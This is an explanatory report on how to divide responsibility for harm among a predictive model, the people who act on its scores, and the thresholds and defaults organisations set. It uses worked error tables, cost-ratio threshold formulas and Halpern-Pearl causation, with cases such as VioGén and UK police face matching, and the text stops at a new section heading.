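# Attributing harm to AI decision support when humans set the thresholds

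## What are the parts of a decision made with an AI score?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, ranking, match or recommendation and leaves the action to that person. Child welfare agencies use such tools to choose which reports to investigate, police forces to judge who needs protection, hospitals to sort patients and armed forces to find targets. The organisation using the tool normally sets a threshold, which is the score at which the tool flags a case or some action becomes the default. When such a decision ends in harm, the model that produced the score, the person who acted on it (the operator) and the rules that person worked under may each have contributed. Attribution means working out how much each did, and the parties seldom agree.

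In December 2017 the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services gave up Rapid Safety Feedback, a program that scored children from 1 to 100 after a call to the state's abuse hotline. The score was meant to express the risk that a child would die or suffer severe injury within two years. Beverly Walker, the department's director, said the program "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017). The developer, a nonprofit called Eckerd Connects, replied that the department had supplied data with multiple errors. It added that experienced reviewers trained on the model, not front-line caseworkers, should use the scores to go back over cases. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes a Chicago Tribune report that alerts had overwhelmed caseworkers, with more than 4,100 children assigned a probability of 90% or higher. Yet the program had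 not given a high score to Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who died that April after at least ten abuse investigations.

All of these accounts can be true at once, because each concerns a different part of the decision.

### One case, from prediction target to result

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025) uses the term "chain of harm" for the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm that follows. The chain in this report starts earlier because much of what people argued about in Illinois happened before deployment.

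A hypothetical screening office receives 10,000 reports a year and checks them for a condition that calls for action, such as a child in danger or an untreated illness. Software scores every report, a screener sees the score, and somebody either investigates or closes the file. By the time a report reaches the screener, other people have made most of the choices that affect it.

The first choice is what to predict, which the developer and organisation usually settle together. Spanish police use VioGén to assess women who report violence by a partner. It estimates the risk of repeat abuse, but press investigations have judged it largely by killings. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, found that in a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women killed had been scored as negligible or low risk. A model could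 rank women fairly well by their risk of another assault and still be a poor guide to murder, which is far rarer. If so, part of the fault would lie in the choice of what to predict, and a better statistical model of repeat abuse would not fix it.

The next parts are the data, which the organisation's own staff mostly record, and the model, which the developer builds. A model can contain plain mistakes. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its results were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. Models also contain design decisions that are not mistakes, such as how to group risk scores. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny Family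 Screening Tool (a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania), argues that such decisions work as policy decisions, even when developers present them as technical.

The parties to a decision need to agree on what the score means, and in Illinois they did not. Taken literally, a 90% probability for 4,100 children implies about 3,700 deaths or severe injuries within two years. Eckerd Connects said the score showed only how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and severe maltreatment, and conceded that the wording on the department's portal had been confusing. It also pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. That is a fair point if the score is a ranking, but it does little to help a caseworker whose screen shows a 90% chance of death.

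The organisation normally controls the next two links, the threshold and the default action (what happens if nobody objects). Both are policy choices fixed in advance, whether in a manual or in the software. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, changed detention outcomes by removing the "release" recommendation from its risk assessment tool, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*. Rules for staff can also turn an estimate into a decision, whatever the developer intended. The insurance contractor naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need a nursing home. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a company spokesperson says the predictions "are estimates only". But according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, internal documents required case managers to keep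 stays within 3% of the prediction in 2022 and within 1% in 2023, and those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal.

Australians are now arguing over a default of this sort. The country's Integrated Assessment Tool, which the ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes as a rules-based algorithm, sorts older people into funding levels for care at home. An override is an operator's decision against the tool's recommendation or default, and the rules here allow very few. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an October 2025 notice that permits overrides for short-term programs and residential care, but tells assessors not to use them to change a person's continuing level of home support. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) quotes an assessor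 who objects, "as a clinician I cannot simply override an outcome", although assessors had been told in training months earlier that they could.

Explaining the government's reason for the rule, senior official Greg Pugh told a Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) finds flaws in the tool, but also argues that the program's design features ration access and limit public spending. On that view, even a flawless algorithm would leave some people with too little care.

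The next part of the decision is the operator. How much a screener can do depends on the time, information and authority the organisation allows. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,000 reports takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time post. Spending an hour on each takes about six posts. Operators may also have authority on paper that is too risky to use. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, which scores patients for the risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says it should only inform doctors, but many US states require prescribers to consult the program, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore rely heavily on the score.

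Several operators may be involved, and a sound decision by one may not reach the next. On 20 October 2025, the Omnilert camera system flagged a possible gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, but the student was holding a bag of chips. In the Baltimore Banner's timeline, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal was enlarging the image on a phone and missed the cancellation message. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to a school police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the student. According to the Baltimore Sun (2025), the company said the alert was a false positive but the system had responded as designed.

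The last part is the result, which nobody involved fully controls. An investigator may arrive too late, or a violent partner may act despite police protection.

### The errors, counted

Suppose the condition is present in 500 of the office's 10,000 cases. That share, 5%, is the base rate. The office has chosen a strict threshold, at which the tool correctly flags 60% of the 500 and wrongly flags 4% of the other 9,500.

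| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 correct flags | 380 false positives | 680 |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives (misses) | 9,120 correct non-flags | 9,320 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a case that the tool flags although the condition is absent. A false negative, or miss, is a case that it leaves unflagged although the condition is present. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the condition is present, here 300 out of 680, or 44%. The same figure follows from the rates alone:

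precision = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95) = 0.030 / 0.068 ≈ 0.44

The 380 people wrongly flagged make up 56% of everyone flagged but only 4% of the people without the condition. Much of the public argument about such tools is between developers who cite the second kind of figure and critics who cite the first, and both can be accurate. The two percentages differ so much because the base rate is low. When healthy or innocent cases outnumber the others by 19 to 1, a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If the base rate were 1% and the tool's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 13%.

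Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging this tool. It classifies 94.2% of cases correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would be right in 95%. The flags are still informative, because a flagged case is almost nine times as likely as the average case to have the condition.

The invented precision figure is not unusually low. CalMatters (2025) reports that at the end of 2020 California paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software had given applicants fraud scores, and that the state later confirmed about 600,000 of the claims as legitimate. Precision was therefore about 45% at best, because some of the remaining claims may also have been legitimate.

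The miss rate also depends on the denominator. The office's tool misses 40% of the people with the condition, but only about 2% of the unflagged cases are misses. The VioGén finding that 55 of 98 murdered women had negligible or low scores is the first kind of figure, because its denominator is the people harmed. The Star also gives rates by score, with about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% at low risk reporting further harm. The two sets of figures are compatible. Each figure holds for a given threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce misses increases false positives, and vice versa.

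### When the input is wrong

Bad data is a separate possible cause of harm. If the office's file lists a violent former partner as still living at an old address, a sound model will compute a wrong score from it, and a careful screener who sees only the score cannot detect the error. A clerk in another agency may have made that error years earlier. Errors in the records the developer used to build the model can distort the scores even of people whose own files are accurate.

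A fairly clean test for an error in a single file is to correct the record, rerun the same model and see whether the score crosses the threshold. Eckerd Connects claimed that with more accurate information the results in Illinois "would have been different", but its statement includes no such rerun. The department's plans lend the claim some support. According to the Associated Press, the department wanted to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and it was considering legislation to let it keep records of past unproven allegations. If the law had required the department to delete records that mattered, what looks like a data error was partly a policy choice.

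Operators also shape the data. The Australian department told senators that its tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it", which shifts attention from the algorithm to the assessors. But the algorithm does not use the free-text notes in which assessors describe what the set questions leave out. HelloCare also reports that one assessor described manipulating inputs to get clients a better result. The source is a Facebook group, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but staff who cannot change the output have a clear incentive to change the inputs.

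### Following the score and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Hoffmann gives the case of an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Voice-recognition software, used to detect people who had sat the test for others, flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid. A rate of 97% was strong evidence of a fault in the software, yet the reviewers marked more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable, and the government cancelled visas on that basis. Operators also make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct alerts, often after a long run of false ones. In the invented office, a screener who dismissed all 680 flags would be right about 380 of them but would miss the 300 cases that the tool had correctly flagged.

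How often operators agree with a tool does not show whether they rely on it too much or too little. Spanish officers accepted VioGén's scores about 95% of the time. In Allegheny County, social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to an Associated Press story on the Pulitzer Center's site. The Spanish officers' rate of agreement would be reasonable if the scores were nearly always good, and the social workers' disagreement would be harmful if they were overruling scores that were right. Detecting automation bias requires cases in which the score was wrong and the operator had the evidence to see it.

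### Causation, blame and liability

Suppose the office closes a report that scored just under the threshold, and the person concerned comes to harm. To find the causes, we ask whether the harm would still have happened with a better model, a lower threshold or a screener who read the whole file. More than one part of the decision can be a cause by this test. At Kenwood, the police would probably have stayed away if either the alert or the principal's report had been missing. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad outcomes have "multiple failure points".

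Blame is a judgement about conduct. It depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what their role required of them. A screener who follows the default when nothing in the file contradicts it may help cause the harm but deserve no blame. A screener who never opens the file deserves some blame, even if reading it would have changed nothing. Liability is the legal responsibility to pay or answer for the harm, and it can fall on an employer who did nothing wrong.

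People confuse these with one another without noticing. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a Spanish chief inspector discussed a woman whose score had kept her from being a police priority. The inspector admitted that VioGén fails, denied that it had triggered the murder, and added, "The only guilty party is the person who killed Lina." The last remark is about guilt, and even if it is right, it has no bearing on whether a higher score would have brought protection that kept her alive.

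In Australia, the law makes an official called an assessment delegate responsible for the classification decision but forbids the delegate to depart from the algorithm's result. When asked at the Senate hearing what the delegate decides, a department representative said that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the information in it represents the person accurately. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman wants delegates to be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test how often results are inappropriate. By the time of the hearing, the department had finished 181 of about 800 requested internal reviews and changed the decision in 24. These figures don't give an error rate for the tool, because people who ask for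 a review are not a random sample.

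## How much harm does the threshold decide?

The screening office's strict threshold left 200 people with the condition unflagged. Suppose one of them dies, the newspapers find out, and the office lowers the threshold while keeping the same software, data and staff. The tool now flags 80% of the people with the condition and 12% of everyone else.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
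| Correct flags | 300 | 400 |
| Misses | 200 | 100 |
| False positives | 380 | 1,140 |
| All flags | 680 | 1,540 |
| Precision | 44% | 26% |

The change halves the misses and triples the false positives. The office avoids 100 misses but adds 760 false positives, or 7.6 for each miss avoided. If one of those 760 people suffers through a needless investigation, the lower threshold is clearly a cause, since the same model would not have flagged that person a month earlier. The model still matters, because no change of threshold can reduce both kinds of error at once. A better model might have done so by finding 400 of the 500 cases with the original 680 flags.

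British police hold about 19 million custody photographs in a national database and use face-matching software made by Cognitec to compare them with pictures of unknown suspects. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested that software on a smaller set of about 180,000 images. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, searches for people not in the set never produced a false match, and searches for people in it found the right person 91.9% of the time. At 0.8, searches for people not in the set produced false matches 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women). The bias is a property of the algorithm, but the threshold determined whether it led to false matches. Even at 0.9, the software was less accurate for some groups, finding 98% of Asian subjects but only 87% of Black subjects.

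In September 2024, the police chiefs' council learned of the bias from an earlier review and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That drop includes avoided false matches as well as lost leads, so it probably overstates the loss of leads.

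### The costs behind a threshold

An organisation can work out where to put its threshold if it is willing to say how bad each error is. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a miss, each compared with handling the case correctly, and let p be the probability that the condition is present. Acting on a case is a mistake only if the condition is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is therefore better when

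p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a child's death, but somebody does have to judge how much worse it is than a needless investigation. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the same result for a calibrated model, one whose scores match real frequencies, so that about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% have the condition. The Illinois scores would not have been calibrated if, as their developer said, they measured only resemblance to past cases.

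The rule can also be used to infer from a threshold how an organisation weighs misses against false positives. An organisation that sets a threshold of 0.10 is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false positive, whether or not anyone there has said so. A screening office that prefers the looser threshold is treating a miss as at least 7.6 times as bad. These ratios are good evidence of how a policy weighs the two errors but weaker evidence of what the managers believed, since they may not have known the error rates or had enough staff to choose differently.

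Doctors disagree widely about how much worse a missed cancer is than a false positive. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, but clinicians from several countries gave figures between 5% and 40%. A 5% threshold treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false positive, while a 40% threshold treats it as only 1.5 times as bad. A patient with a 20% risk could therefore get either operation depending on the surgeon's threshold, even if the model made no error.

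The nine-to-one ratio applies to patients right at the 10% threshold. Most flagged patients score well above it, so fewer than nine in ten flags are false. Among 894 patients in a later study, ADNEX put 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours above the threshold, and 20 malignant ones below it.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) call the ratio "typically subjective" and expect it to vary between clinicians and between patients. That is tolerable in medicine, because patients can often say which mistake they fear more, but a family under investigation has no such say. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) shows how to choose a threshold based on the organisation's exposure to liability. An insurer can sensibly calculate this, but the organisation's liability may differ from the harm to the people scored. If a missed case leads to a lawsuit and a needless investigation doesn't, the threshold that suits the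 organisation will be lower than the one that suits the public.

Decision curve analysis is a way to judge a model without first settling on one ratio. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) starts from the assumption that the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment reveals how that patient weighs the two errors. For each such threshold probability t, the analyst calculates a net benefit:

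net benefit = (correct flags / all cases) − (false positives / all cases) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) equals c_FP / c_FN, so it converts false positives into the same units as correct flags. The decision curve plots net benefit against t, and the analyst compares it with the results of treating everyone and of treating nobody. A model that does worse than both over the plausible range of t has no practical use, however well it ranks patients. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, consider it an advantage that the method needs no outside data on costs or preferences.

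The table below gives the net benefit of each of the office's two thresholds, in correct flags per 10,000 cases. For simplicity, it keeps the thresholds fixed, whereas a full decision curve moves the cut-off along with t. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| How many times as bad a miss is | t | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 205 | 115 | −1,875 |
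| 9 | 0.10 | 258 | 273 | −556 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 280 | 340 | 0 |

People who disagree about which threshold is better may therefore agree on every fact about the tool. The method also shows how much a model adds. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, Van Calster and colleagues report a net benefit of 0.44. Based on their counts, giving every patient advanced surgery without using a model would have scored about 0.43, because nearly half the tumours were malignant and the threshold was low. The model was only slightly better for those patients at that threshold.

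Flores and colleagues show that ranking tools by accuracy, the most familiar measure, amounts to treating a miss and a false positive as equally bad. Few child welfare agencies or hospitals would accept that equal weighting if asked directly. The looser threshold lowers accuracy from 94.2% to 87.6%, but an office that regards a miss as nine times as bad as a false positive is better off with it. Flores and colleagues also had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers used accuracy at two of these, a general machine learning conference and one devoted to fairness and accountability.

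### What "a 10% error rate" means

A developer who promises an error rate of 10% may mean that 10% of flags are wrong. Precision is then 90%, so 140 of 1,400 people flagged are false positives.

But the phrase may equally mean that the tool errs on 10% of the people with the condition and 10% of those without it. In the screening office, with its 5% base rate, such a tool correctly flags 450 of the 500 people with the condition and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 without it, so precision across the same 1,400 flags is now 32%. The phrase could also mean that the tool gets 10% of all cases wrong, which doesn't specify how many of the 1,000 errors are misses.

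The first two readings would agree if half of all cases had the condition. They differ most for tools that search for rare conditions in large populations, so for those tools it matters which reading people had in mind when they accepted an error rate. The Israeli military, for example, reportedly accepted an error of about 10% in its targeting tool Lavender.

### Capacity and drift

Many organisations use top-k selection rather than choosing a probability. They decide how many cases their staff can handle and take that number from the top of the ranking. The threshold is then the score of the last accepted case, so it changes with the workload.

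Suppose the office can afford 680 investigations and the number of reports doubles to 20,000, with the same base rate. Now 1,000 people have the condition, so even a perfect model would leave 320 of them without an investigation. The score needed to trigger an investigation rises, although nobody has decided that a miss is less serious. If a child who scores just below the new threshold comes to harm, the budget is a more plausible cause than the software.

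The opposite mistake is to set the threshold from the model's predictions and ignore how many cases the staff can handle. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) proves that a threshold chosen this way can be worse than the best available one, by an amount that depends on the ratio of capacity to cases. An office that can investigate 680 cases gains little from a threshold that flags 1,540, unless somebody also decides which 680 come first. A hospital choosing the threshold for a sepsis alert has the same problem because its nurses' time is limited.

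A fixed threshold has a different weakness, because the errors it produces can change even when the threshold doesn't. If the base rate in the office rises from 5% to 10%, and the strict threshold still catches 60% of people with the condition and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, misses double from 200 to 400. Precision rises from 44% to 63%, so a manager who watched only precision would conclude that the tool was improving.

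The risk that a given score represents can also change over time. ADNEX's developers built it on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In the later study, of patients recruited from 2015 to 2019, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied. Differences between hospitals may explain part of the gap, but either way a score of 10% now corresponds to a higher risk, and the old cut-off leads to more missed cancers than the people who chose it intended. Recalibrating the model to the new patients raised the share of cancers it caught and lowered its precision. Similarly, the National Physical Laboratory says police may have to adjust the threshold for face matching as the quality of their images varies. Keeping a threshold unchanged is also a policy choice, and somebody has to check that it still has the effect it had when the organisation adopted it.

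### Better predictions or more places

If people come to harm because a programme didn't reach them, a better model or a larger programme might have reached them. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the two with a "prediction-access ratio", which is the welfare gain from a small increase in the number of people helped divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. In a simple linear model the ratio is γ/α, where γ² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictor explains and α is the share of the population that the programme can help. If the predictor explains 4% of the variation (γ = 0.2) and the programme has places for 2% of people, the ratio is 10. Improving prediction is then the better investment only if adding places costs more than ten times as much.

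Intuitively, when most people would benefit from help, helping two of them is easier than working out which one would benefit more.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the idea to programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. In their theoretical model, better prediction matters most when existing predictions are nearly worthless or nearly perfect. In between, where most real systems operate, extra screening capacity usually achieves more. They tested this on records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. Their predictive model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is normal for predictions of this kind. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Using the model to screen 10% of jobseekers identified 28% of these long-term cases, and screening 25% identified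 56%. Finding three quarters of them would require screening about 40% of jobseekers.

Changing the model made less difference. When the researchers replaced it with a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper, the share of high-risk jobseekers found fell by 1% to 8%. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a related finding that early warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without predicting any individual pupil's risk.

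These results suggest looking at the budget before the algorithm when a jobseeker misses out on support. They don't apply to every tool, because Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm, and Perdomo restricts the argument to goods that mostly benefit the people who receive them. An unneeded offer of job training wastes some money, but an unneeded visit from child protection officers can do lasting damage to a family. Assuming that false positives are harmless would leave out any such damage from the office's 760 extra false positives.

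### Is an accepted error rate a value judgement?

If every threshold implies a cost ratio, then whoever accepts an error rate makes a moral choice as well as a technical one. Rudner (1953) reached this conclusion about science in general in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that because no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

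One reply, which many developers of decision-support tools accept, is that scientists need only state the probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that anyone who states a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His answer seems correct, but it doesn't show that the judgement involved is large. A developer who supplies well-tested probabilities without setting a threshold leaves most of the weighing to the organisation.

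Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take such risks long before they announce a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Officials who receive only the conclusion cannot weigh those earlier risks. Douglas's main example is research on whether dioxin causes cancer. Scientists had to choose among three readings of the same rat liver slides and decide whether to assume that some dose was safe. Countries that made that assumption set permitted levels about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

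The builders of a screening tool make choices of the same kind. Before training the model, they must decide whether an ambiguous old case counts as abuse. A broad definition raises scores, and nobody setting the threshold years later can see that effect. So even with the best intentions, developers cannot leave all the value judgements to the people who set the threshold. Douglas also holds that experts are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their errors because other people treat their statements as authoritative. This claim depends on the premise that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else. Douglas does not defend that premise, but it is hard to see why software developers would be exempt.

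### When the developer's figures are wrong

An organisation accused of choosing a harmful threshold may reply that it relied on the error rates the developer gave it, and that if those were false, the developer is responsible.

Suppose the developer had told the screening office that the looser threshold would wrongly flag only 4% of people without the condition, when the true figure was 12%. On the stated figures, the office would avoid 100 misses with no extra false positives, and any office would accept that. Whether the truth would have changed the decision depends on how much worse the office considers a miss than a false positive. An office that regards a miss as five times as bad would have rejected the looser threshold, because it adds 7.6 false positives for each miss avoided. In that case, the false statement caused the 760 extra false positives and also prevented 100 misses. An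 office that regards a miss as nine times as bad would have lowered the threshold anyway, so the false statement would not have changed who was flagged, though the developer would still deserve blame for it.

The defence also weakens over time. By the developer's figures, the office should see 780 flags a year, but it sees 1,540. The office can notice this without knowing how the cases turned out, and once it has noticed, keeping the threshold is its own decision. A false claim about misses is harder to detect because offices seldom follow up the cases they close.

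An organisation can have accurate figures and still make a mistake, perhaps because it took "a 10% error rate" to mean 90% precision, or because its population differs from the one in the developer's tests. Responsibility then depends on who could have noticed the mistake. A developer who knows that the base rate is 5% can easily give the expected number of false positives, and invites misreading by giving only a percentage.

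The British police chiefs cannot use this defence for their reversal, since they knew about the bias when they lowered the face-matching threshold again. They have to rely on the operators' checks instead. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained user and an investigating officer must both check every possible match before anyone acts on it. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so it did not measure how many false matches those checks catch. Outsiders had even less information. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then, more than a year had passed since the chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again.

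## What does it mean for one part to have caused a particular harm?

The screening office now wrongly flags 1,140 people, 380 of whom the old threshold would also have flagged. The lower threshold clearly harmed some of the other 760, but it is harder to show that it harmed one particular family.

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, by which an act causes an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. It usually works. At Kenwood High School, for example, both the camera's alert and the principal's report pass it. The test fails when either of two things would have been enough to cause the injury on its own.

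### When either of two things was enough

Suppose the tool flags a family in which nothing is wrong. The office opens an investigation into a flagged family if a screener approves the flag. By default, it also opens one if anyone has reported the family before, whatever the screener decides. Someone has reported this family before, and the screener approves the flag without opening the file.

If the screener had rejected the flag, the default would have started the investigation anyway. If the office had had no default, the screener's approval would have started it. So neither the careless approval nor the default passes the but-for test, and the screener and the office can each truthfully say they made no difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The false flag does pass the test, because neither the approval nor the default would have started the investigation without it. An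 inquiry that used only the but-for test would therefore find that the software was the sole cause.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in *Causes and Explanations* (2001). Their account of "actual causation", meaning the causation of one particular event, works in steps:

1. Describe the case with variables and an equation for each. Here the flag F, the screener's approval S, the default D and the investigation I are each 1 (it happened) or 0. For this family and this screener, S = F, D = F and I = max(S, D).
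2. Check that the suspected cause and the harm both happened.
3. Look for a change to the other variables that would make the harm depend on the suspected cause. With the default switched off (D = 0), there is an investigation if the screener approves and none otherwise. The approval is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the default.
4. Check that the suspected cause still produces the harm after that change, even if the events in between are set back to what they really were.
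5. Remove anything inessential, so that "approving the flag and sneezing" is not a cause.

The fourth step deals with cases in which one route produces the outcome before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw would otherwise have broken the bottle, but we don't call it a cause because his rock never hit. Suppose similarly that the screener approves an investigation at noon that the default would have opened at five o'clock. The approval caused the investigation and the default did not. Reaching that answer requires a variable for which route opened the investigation. If the office records only that an investigation began, nobody can tell this case from the previous one.

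Halpern tightened the account in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The revised definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so we can no longer switch off the default. In the original story, neither the approval nor the default is now a cause alone. The two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them. The disagreement matters little for the screening office, because both the screener and the default belong in the explanation under either version.

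Legal scholars have their own fix, the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). An event counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that event. The approval counts as a cause because the flag and the approval were enough together. Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "enough". If someone poisons a woman's tea and someone else shoots her dead before the poison works, the poison and her drinking it look like a sufficient set, even though the shot killed her.

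### What the model leaves out

The Halpern-Pearl account identifies causes only relative to a model, and people can disagree about the model. Halpern describes a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. Most people would name the drinking as the cause, but a road engineer may name the sharp curve, and a politician may name the law that lets 18-year-olds drink. Each person's model treats different things as changeable, and only those things can be causes in that model.

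Halpern sees this as an advantage because it makes clear what people are really arguing about. It also lets each party leave itself out of the list of causes. If the screening office treats its default as a given, rather than something it could have changed, the default no longer counts as a cause. Neither does the screener's approval, because it can make no difference while the default is fixed, so the software is again the only cause left.

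The level of a threshold can also determine which errors are causes. In an example from Halpern's 2015 paper, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and the fish die. Which company caused the deaths depends on how much pollutant was needed to kill the fish. Similarly, if two errors in a family's record add 100 and 60 points to a risk score that would otherwise be zero, which error caused the score to cross the threshold depends on where the threshold was set.

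| Threshold | The 100-point error | The 60-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 points | But-for cause | But-for cause |
| 80 points | But-for cause | Not a cause |
| 50 points | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |

The table follows the revised definition. The errors are the same in every row, but at a threshold of 50, the clerk responsible for either error can say that the tool would have flagged the family without it. Lowering a threshold may therefore weaken the but-for case against the people who supplied bad data, even though it increases the number of people whom bad data can harm.

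### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no verdict into a number. If something is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on it. If it is not a cause, its degree is zero. They illustrate this with elections. When a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

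For the wrongly flagged family, the flag has a degree of responsibility of 1. The careless approval has a degree of 1/2, because one other change, removing the default, would make it decisive. The default also has a degree of 1/2. If a supervisor had separately ordered an investigation, the approval, the default and the order would each have a degree of 1/3.

The first three of these numbers add up to 2, so they are not shares. If an investigation had needed both the approval and the default, each would have been decisive and had a degree of responsibility of 1. Similarly, two staff members had to agree before an English test result became invalid, so each had a degree of 1, and neither could reduce it by pointing out that the other had also agreed.

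The formula can also give parties equal scores despite differences that seem important. Suppose a supervisor has to countersign the screener's approval, while the default can still trigger the investigation by itself. Preventing the investigation now means removing the default and persuading either the screener or the supervisor to refuse. All three get 1/2, although the default must be removed in either case and only one of the two people has to refuse. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this objection with a case of the same structure. It gives the indispensable party a larger share by using Shapley values, which average each party's contribution over many combinations.

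Halpern calls 1/(k + 1) "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives, such as 1/2^k or giving some changes more weight than others. Experiments that Halpern cites found that people judge responsibility in roughly this way, but later work suggested that they also consider how many different ways there are of making an act decisive. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) applies the formula to a classifier's inputs, counting how many other inputs would have to change before changing a given input would alter the result. This requires no access to the model's internal workings, so a family's lawyer could use it to find out which entries in the file mattered most, provided that the office let the lawyer run the tool.

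*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a much stricter standard, under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. The screener does not meet this standard because of the default, but a manager with the power to raise the threshold above the family's score does. The standard is too lenient on operators who are careless while believing that their decision counts, but it does identify who had control.

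### The probability of necessity

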